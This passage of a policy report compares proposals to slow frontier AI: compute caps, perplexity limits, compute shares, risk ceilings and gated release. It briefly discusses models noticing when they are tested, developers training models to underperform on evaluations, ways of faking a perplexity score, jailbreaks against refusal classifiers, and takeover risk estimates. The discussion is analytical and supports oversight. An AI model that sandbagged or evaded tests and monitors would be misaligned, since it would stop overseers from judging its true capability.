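|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; post-training, 10^23 | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Forbidden (36 times the cap) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | Forbidden (3.6 times the cap) |
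| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | Needs a licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | Needs a licence |

The caps have different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from becoming any more capable, possibly for decades, so they set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in 2025. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. They chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will let a run of that size produce a more capable model by the time a treaty takes effect.

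A cap of 10^27 FLOP leaves far more room. In 2024 Heim and Koessler described runs of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as above the frontier of the time. Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence for any run over 10^25 FLOP, so regulators could refuse a worrying run well below the cap. Their speed limits may also constrain a run before the cap does. If a single run had to stay within Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, it could perform only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation.

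The level of the cap also determines who is bound by it. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26. At the same prices, a run of 10^27 would cost $700 million, which only a few companies and governments could pay. A run of 10^24 would cost $700,000, so a cap at that level would also bind start-ups and some university laboratories.

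### The case for measuring computation

Heim and Koessler consider training computation the best available measure for picking out models that deserve scrutiny. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. The total is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when capability tests are not possible. Cloud companies can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Because large runs are expensive, a threshold mostly spares small firms. It is also hard to evade, since a developer that cuts its computation while using the same methods gets a weaker model.

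More computation lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. For example, specialised biological models generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

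Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using computation only as a first filter, and would mostly leave the choice of safety measures to later tests. Mistakes matter less with a filter than with a cap, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses a filter's threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing, while a cap would prevent the model from being built. Heim and Koessler also advise setting higher thresholds for stricter requirements, which fits a ban at 10^27 operations much better than one at 10^24.

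Scher and colleagues agree that capability would be a better basis for a limit. They limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, and they fear that a mistake could be irreversible. Heim and Koessler's filter is enough if a dangerous model can be tested and withdrawn in time, but if training the model is itself the disaster, only a limit that applies beforehand will help. To make some allowance for harmless models, the draft treaty lets its technical body approve larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

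### How fast a cap would have to fall

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. A cap has to fall at the same rate to hold capability constant. If the computation needed shrinks by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at C₀ must be C₀ ÷ r^t after t years.

The table applies this to a cap of 10^25 FLOP over two years. The last column uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that 16 H100s, the largest cluster their treaty would leave unmonitored, can perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days.

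| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap after two years | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 weeks |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 days |

At the slowest of these rates, the cap still restricts mainly organisations with a data centre, but at the fastest, someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could exceed it over a weekend. The rate also affects how much the choice between 10^24 and 10^27 matters in the long run, because the thousandfold gap equals about six years of progress at a factor of 3 a year but only 20 months at a factor of 60.

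The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Measuring progress over longer periods is difficult because models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this rule:

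score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Software finds the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models' scores link the benchmarks used to test them.

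Using this scale, Ho and colleagues found efficiency gains that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. The scale treats capability as a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. For instance, it predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The factors of 16 and 60 come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. For each of several capability levels, the author found the models that had reached it with less computation than any before them and drew a line through them. The median of the slopes gives a factor of 16 a year. An average of the slopes, with the capability levels weighted by the author's judgement, gives 60. Both figures describe catch-up progress,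 which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's capability falls. This is the right quantity for a cap meant to keep a known capability out of reach.

These lines often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the same method sometimes yields absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Statistical models like those Ho uses are steadier but depend on assumptions that may be wrong. One of his earlier papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Companies also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

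The Epoch AI author's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. MIRI's author expects about 20, with a range of 2 to 200. Over two years, MIRI's range would put the lowered cap anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold spread. Governments could hardly base a treaty's schedule of cuts on so wide a range. They would have to keep testing new models trained just below the cap and lower the cap when those models became too capable. Scher and colleagues provide for such tests on the runs they would allow under monitoring.

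A weakness of the proposed treaty is that either the United States or China could block a lasting reduction in the cap by withholding approval. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and each of the two countries would have a veto on the council.

A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though that is far beyond the runs the researchers carried out. A University of Chicago team also reports, in Epoch AI's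 *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and validate. If both findings hold, developers confined to small runs would make fewer large discoveries and benefit less from them, so the cap would not need to fall as fast as the table suggests.

Better training data probably accounts for many of the gains, though, and those gains may survive a cap more easily. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the computation. Developers could still use the outputs of existing models to train new ones after a cap took effect.

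### Post-training

A developer can stay within a cap on pre-training, the first stage of training, and then improve the model in post-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, and they advised leaving it out of the total because re-measuring every adapted version of a model would be burdensome. They suggested setting thresholds up to ten times lower to allow for gains from post-training. The EU's AI Act instead counts computation from all stages before release, including the generation of artificial training data. This now looks like the safer choice, because reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, depend heavily on post-training, and companies publish little about how much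 of it they do.

Scher and colleagues aim their separate post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP chiefly at models that exist before the treaty. Many of those models' weights are already public, but a treaty can still forbid large improvements to the models. For the example model, post-training at the usual 1 per cent would take 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the cap.

A developer could still split the work into a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, each just below the monitoring threshold, and reach 9 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Regulators could prevent this by counting all the training a set of weights has received, but they would need a reliable record of each model's history.

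### Longer inference

A training cap does not restrict how long a finished model may reason or how many attempts it may make, although both can raise its performance. Developers can also use inference to produce training data by having a model solve problems and training the next model on its best solutions.

One fix is to lower the training threshold so that a model stays below the feared capability even when given plenty of time to think. Governments would have to lower it again whenever developers found better ways to use inference, just as they would for algorithmic progress. This works only for models not yet trained. Scher and colleagues accept that governments must also control inference once a model exists that can do catastrophic harm or much of the work of AI research. They expect this to be harder, because it is easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether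 an existing one is doing something dangerous. In 2025 they judged that existing models were not yet an obvious problem in this respect, which is a large part of their case for acting early.

### Training across many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results at every step over very fast connections, so they usually sit in one building or a few neighbouring ones. In distributed training, groups of chips at separate sites each train a copy of the model for many steps and combine their results only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, or about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, using computers on three continents.

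Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their cap of 10^24 FLOP. Fifty such clusters working together would need about two weeks if they lost no efficiency, and a month if they lost half. The draft treaty therefore treats chips at different sites as one cluster if they work on the same task. It also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site that had to hold a whole copy of the model could train one with at most about 80 billion weights.

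These rules make the practice illegal, but inspectors would still have to find the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training over slow connections makes any threshold harder to maintain, because developers can use smaller facilities and even consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues also propose banning research on distributed training.

### Restricting research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues argue that a cap cannot fall indefinitely, because it would eventually reach people's home computers, and they doubt that governments could monitor those or should want to. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at the older rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips and make the cap irrelevant.

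Their treaty would restrict research on distributed training, on advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips, and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Some of this research could continue under supervision. The rest would be prohibited, and states could not fund, publish or teach it. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list and would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but the version on the If Anyone Builds It website lets a run go ahead if the treaty's inspectorate does not respond within 30 days. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

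To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials could monitor that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. A small group using ordinary computers to work on a new approach to AI would be very hard to find.

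The United States has controlled knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. It remains unsettled whether that rule is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. The United States also regulated the export of encryption as a munition until 1996, but that precedent is less encouraging because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

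Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, because it would give up useful technology, impose costs on industry and give governments powers that they could abuse. They answer that a race to superintelligence could concentrate power far more dangerously. It would still be hard to define which research to restrict, since a more efficient way to train a medical model will often work for a general one too. The treaty's definition of training methods includes the selection and generation of data, so if better data drives much of the progress, inspectors would have to police work that many companies regard as routine. The restrictions could also hinder safety research, which helped produce a method that is now standard in making chatbots, training models on human judgements of their answers.

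Imperfect restrictions could still make a cap last longer. If they reduced yearly efficiency gains from 16-fold to 3-fold, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would need to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 over two years instead of 3.9 × 10^22. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the first limit and four weeks to reach the second. The restrictions would least affect states willing to work in secret, which are the parties a treaty most needs to restrain.

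The plan also assumes that people do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces their successors. In such a loop, capability rises quickly without new hardware, and rules that were once adequate soon fall short. The need for large experiments might slow the loop, but interviews and employment records would reveal little about research that a model did on chips its owner had declared for inference.

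## Limits set by measured capability, use of computing power or assessed risk

Governments would have to keep lowering a training cap as methods improve. In the second half of 2026, people at or close to the leading AI companies suggested instead limiting how well a model predicts text, how a company divides its computing power, or how much danger its work creates.

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week later the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for pacing the frontier under American law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the options tentative and say they spent less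 than a week on them. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories. On 22 November *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed limits tied to how well a model predicts text.

| Proposal | Rule | Measure | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | No model beyond an agreed score until monitoring of AI has improved | Perplexity "and other measurements" | None named |
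| Lifland and colleagues: pause | No improvement of frontier models for a time | Whether all computing power goes to outside customers | US government |
| Lifland and colleagues: shares | At least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | Records of what the chips are doing | US government, through independent auditors |
| Lifland and colleagues: risk ceiling | Each company stays below, for example, a 1% risk of catastrophe a month | Average of several assessors' estimates | US government, through independent assessors |
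| Amodei | Checkpoints when a model shows dangerous capabilities | Tests and internal information | Embedded evaluators, with the company's consent |

### How perplexity works

Pachocki thinks of a modern AI system as a predictor trained on a very large body of data. In his view, most other techniques developers use draw out intelligence that this first stage of training has already produced, so he would track how good the predictor is.

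Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Software shows the model the beginning of the sentence and looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

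Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 10 per cent, then "like" 50 per cent and "chocolate" 2 per cent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 2.30. Perplexity is e raised to that power, or 10, which is equivalent to the average uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words. Better predictions lower both scores. A model that gave the same words 20, 50 and 8 per cent would have a log-perplexity of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5.

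OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw its models become much more capable in cybersecurity and mathematics. It had been giving them unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, the new model began answering long-standing questions one after another. The change from 0.99 to 0.76 is numerically small and corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the correct token from 37 to 47 per cent.

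Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going beyond it, with further limits to follow. One possible condition is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as models get better at noticing when they are being tested. He fears that AI could bring a flood of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. OpenAI's score improved much faster in 2026 than before, though the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

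A perplexity limit addresses the main weakness of a training cap, which is that governments would need to adjust it every year to account for algorithmic progress. A developer with better methods gets a lower perplexity from the same computation, so the limit could stay the same. A METR employee, writing personally as Tenobrus, makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. Developers also calculate perplexity throughout a training run, so they could stop before reaching the limit.

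### What a perplexity limit would miss

A limit of this kind could miss large gains in capability. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that, in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of its progress in that time came from post-training and from models that reason before answering. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to exceed GPT-4's score, they could have built something close to GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement.

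Pachocki acknowledges this, saying in a statement quoted by Mint's *Explained* that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. His "other measurements" would presumably have to cover such gains, but he has not said what they would be. Without them, a perplexity limit misses these gains, as a cap on pre-training does.

Choosing the number is also hard. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear when scores reach 0.68 to 0.7, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated halting frontier AI, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Because developers do not know the score at which a dangerous capability will appear, they can only set a limit near the best score they already have experience with.

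Another difficulty is that no model can predict everything, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, an improvement from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, the same improvement removes only a fifth. Pachocki warns that near the floor, small improvements in the score will mean larger jumps in intelligence. Limits set at equal intervals of the score would then allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence between one limit and the next.

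The shape of OpenAI's curve may not be reliable either. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that it comes partly from how OpenAI took the measurements. Zvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it kept only a small amount of data for the test.

### Comparing companies, and hiding a good score

Microsoft's AI chief has objected that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. One reason is that companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, giving the whole file the same probability, so that the negative logarithms of the token probabilities add up to 90 for each. If one company's software cuts the file into 100 tokens and the other's cuts it into 120, the first model scores 0.90 and the second 0.75. On OpenAI's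 scale, that is the difference between GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics.

This part of the problem can be solved by dividing by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens. Agreeing on the test text is harder. A model trained mostly on code will do better on a sample of code than an equally capable model trained mostly on books, and OpenAI's rivals cannot run their models on OpenAI's private files. An independent body could assemble a varied collection of new text, keep it secret and test every company's model on it. Pachocki believes companies could find comparable measures if they first agreed to be open about their results.

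Until then, the score is most useful for comparing models from one company. Don't Worry About the Vase calls that enough for a start and urges Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. A limit could then allow each company a set improvement on its present score. But that would preserve the leader's advantage, so its competitors would have good reason to refuse.

Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look less capable than it is, which means a higher log-perplexity. If the developer ran the test itself, it could raise the score quite easily. For example, it could change the software to move a tenth of the probability in every prediction to meaningless tokens. The probability of each correct token would fall by a tenth, which would add 0.105 to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.76 would then appear to be at about 0.87, close to GPT-4. The model's first choice of token would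 usually stay the same, so it would work almost as well as before.

An evaluator with access to the model could spot this trick and correct for it. A developer would be harder to catch if it left material resembling the test out of pre-training and added it in post-training, after the official measurement. Lifland and colleagues discuss a similar danger with capability tests, where a company trains its model to underperform. They suggest giving the model extra training on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

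These limits require someone with the authority to check compliance, and Pachocki's proposal does not provide one. Business Standard reports that he gave neither a first limit nor a starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify who would verify that developers had reached the safety milestone. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap based on perplexity. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests but, according to Zvi, has not named a specific alternative measure.

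### Fixed shares of computing power

Lifland and colleagues start with a pause because it is the simplest rule to introduce. The US government could order companies to stop improving their frontier models, including those used only by their own staff. It could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their computing power on answering outside customers, so that any training run would be a violation. Lifland and colleagues regard a pause as a stopgap until the government is ready for a rule that allows training to resume.

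The next proposal allows training but leaves little computing power for it. A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore need 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for safety research, leaving at most 5,000 for making its models more capable. Those 5,000 would have to cover training runs, experiments and any AI systems that help with capability research.

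At 40 per cent of top speed, 5,000 H100s perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The Llama-sized training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier would occupy all of them for seven months. The company's whole stock of chips could do it in ten or eleven days.

Some safety research will also make models more capable. In their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that this has the same effect as putting another 5 per cent of the company's computing power into capability research. The company would then progress as if it had 10,000 chips for that research, and the same run would take three and a half months.

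Auditors could find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Lifland and colleagues try to avoid having to make this distinction by requiring companies to publish the research. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and have to give the results to its competitors. Auditors would see the full records and check that the company had published its results and most of its code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design.

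Publication could, however, make the research less relevant, because companies that expect to lose their secrets may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise it to 25 per cent only after seeing that the arrangement produced useful safety work.

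The customer share needs a careful definition too. A company could sell computing power to a subsidiary, or to a friendly start-up that used it for AI research. It could also save customers' conversations and train its next model on them. Auditors would have to know who the customers were and, to some extent, what they were doing.

A percentage also sets no upper limit on research. If the company in the example grew to a million H100-equivalents, its 5 per cent would be 50,000 chips, half its current total. The government would have to raise the minimum shares as companies grew, and Lifland and colleagues recommend adjusting them in response to measured capability. They suggest using a combined index such as Epoch AI's, preferably with some private tests. Such scores are unstable, which makes capability hard to cap directly, but an error would do less damage here because the score would guide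 changes to the shares, not determine whether a company had broken the law.

Lifland and colleagues also point out that a constant percentage slows progress too early, gaining most of the extra months while models are still relatively weak. They would prefer to gain those months later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety. They are confident that strict limits should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits now, but all support trials. Another option is to restrict which models companies may use to automate AI research.

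### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues consider it best in principle to limit risk directly. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. A weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below a ceiling.

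Their example begins when AI fully automates coding and ends when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work. They suppose this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They also suppose regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, they arrive at a risk ceiling of roughly 1 per cent per company per month. They stress that they are very uncertain about all these figures.

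The arithmetic is roughly right. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, and the risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per cent. But the rule is meant to slow companies down. If it stretched the 18 months to 30, companies that stayed at the ceiling throughout would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, the government would have to lower the monthly ceiling to just under 0.6 per cent. A limit on total risk over the whole period would avoid this problem.

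Even a limit of 1 per cent a month allows far more risk than other industries accept. Lifland and colleagues compare it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. One per cent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, and the accident could end human control over the future. They still think companies might struggle to meet the 1 per cent limit while AI was improving rapidly.

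A risk ceiling would reward precautions that don't count under the other limits. A company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a less efficient but safer design, paying for closer monitoring, or withdrawing a model that it caught misbehaving. It would gain nothing from these steps under a rule on computing shares. A risk ceiling would also let the company move faster whenever it had good evidence of safety.

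The risk estimates are the weak point. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 2.6 per cent. With equal weights the average is 1.1 per cent, so the company has to change its plans. If the government gives the most worried assessor a weight of 20 per cent and the others 40 per cent each, the average falls to 0.8 per cent and the company may continue. No experiment can show which assessor was right. Companies would press for lower estimates, and a government could choose the weights to punish a firm it disliked. Rules on computing shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company and violations are easier to demonstrate.

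Assessors would also need to produce figures that they do not yet publish. METR's Frontier Risk Report uses information from many AI companies but contains no numerical estimates of risk.

### Evaluators inside the company

Computing shares and risk ceilings both depend on outsiders who can see what a company is doing. Lifland and colleagues describe several levels of access. At the lowest, auditors read only what the company publishes. With more access, they can also question the company or have it run tests, as METR did for its report. At a higher level, they can use internal systems as an employee would, and METR had gained this kind of access at Anthropic by August 2026. Embedded evaluators go further and work inside the company, where they can follow decisions as staff make them.

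In September, Amodei proposed three steps, starting with evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. His plan includes checkpoints that take effect when a model shows dangerous capabilities, though someone still has to decide what counts as dangerous. An evaluator inside the company can find that a model has reached a checkpoint while only staff are using it, before a rule on release would apply.

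Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). In November, OpenAI also published its perplexity scores, which Pachocki presented as a contribution to shared safety measures. Neither commitment gives evaluators the powers of a regulator. Evaluators who are there by invitation can warn the company and perhaps the public, but they need a contract or a law to stop a training run.

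### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might have supplied some of that authority. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a framework with four layers of oversight that relies mainly on the industry to regulate itself. The Associated Press reports that its provisions include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

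These provisions concern how a company supervises itself. A company with an auditor and a board committee could still train a model of any size unless it also adopted a limit for them to enforce. Altman thinks perplexity could contribute here, because the signatories agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. If they agreed on a common score, the external auditors could check it, but a company that exceeded it would face no legal penalty.

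Congress could pass a binding rule. Business Standard reports that the Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may lead to new attempts to pass AI safety laws. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, so Congress might have to override a veto.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until then, much depends on whether companies keep to limits they set themselves. Anthropic's record is discouraging. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. It dropped the promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety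 work and regular reports on risk.

Anthropic reasons that a company that stops alone does not stop the technology. Its competitors continue, and if they are less careful, frontier models may become more dangerous and the cautious developer may have less influence over them. There is also some merit in openly withdrawing a promise the company no longer expects to keep, because other companies and governments might otherwise make plans that depend on it.

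The criticism is that the exception covers the situation for which the promise was made. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, so it has little need of a pledge. In a close race, keeping the pledge would put the company at a disadvantage, and the new policy lets it continue in that case. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. If every developer reasons this way, all of them may continue with safeguards that each considers inadequate. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

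Anthropic's argument against pausing alone also supports a rule that binds its competitors, and Amodei's September call for coordination is consistent with that argument. Lifland and colleagues think companies could make some progress without a law if they all trusted the same risk assessments. Each could then slow down a little, see whether the others did too, and continue step by step. They compare this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They warn that a single company could end the arrangement by returning to the race.

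## Controlling who gets a model and when

Under gated release, a developer can train any model it likes but can release it only after a check or only to approved users. Governments and companies tried this several times in 2026, so there is more evidence about how it works than there is for a training cap or a perplexity limit.

### Four kinds of gate

A government or a company can require that someone examine a finished model before launch and decide whether outsiders may have it at all. This can stop a danger that shows up in tests, but not one that appears only once millions of people are using the model.

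A developer can also give access only to organisations it has vetted. This keeps the model away from most criminals, and from amateurs who want help with a weapon, and lets people who defend computer networks use it first. A dishonest employee of a vetted organisation could still misuse it.

More often, companies release a public version that refuses certain requests. They train the model to decline and add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block any that look dangerous. Someone who wants the model's help to attack a hospital's network then needs a jailbreak, a way of getting round the refusals. Refusals work poorly when harmful and harmless requests look alike, since a programmer and an attacker may both ask for the flaws in the same piece of code.

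The fourth gate is to withhold the weights, so that outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service. This stops them from removing the refusals with a little further training, or from passing the model to people who would have failed the vetting. Vetted access and refusals therefore work only while the developer withholds the weights. Approval before launch does not depend on withholding them, since a regulator could also examine a model whose developer intends to publish the weights.

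Controls on a model's release do not protect against misuse by the developer, or against damage the model does while the developer's own staff are using it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, explains why the company kept the model from the public. In tests, the model could find and exploit, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes how Amazon's cloud service restricts access to organisations on an approved list.

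No law required Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview off general sale, and neither did its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had formally assessed that catastrophic risks remained low. A rule that restricted sale only when a developer's own risk policy required it would therefore have allowed the model's general sale.

On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on the partners' work, said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release a Mythos-level model to the public. Eighteen days later, Anthropic publicly released one, Claude Fable 5, which refuses many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient less than three months earlier. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model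 with fewer safeguards, only to approved partners.

Anthropic says it doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, and that outside testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful abilities. The company chose the standard, judged whether it had met it, and stood to earn money if it passed, though the safeguards may have improved enough within that month.

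Anthropic has kept the two versions separate. By November, its *Claude Mythos 5.2* offered the less restricted model to security teams and life scientists who applied through verification programmes, and everyone else could use Fable 5.2. The refusals seem to reduce performance only slightly in neighbouring fields. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent.

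### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government restricted who could use it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everybody.

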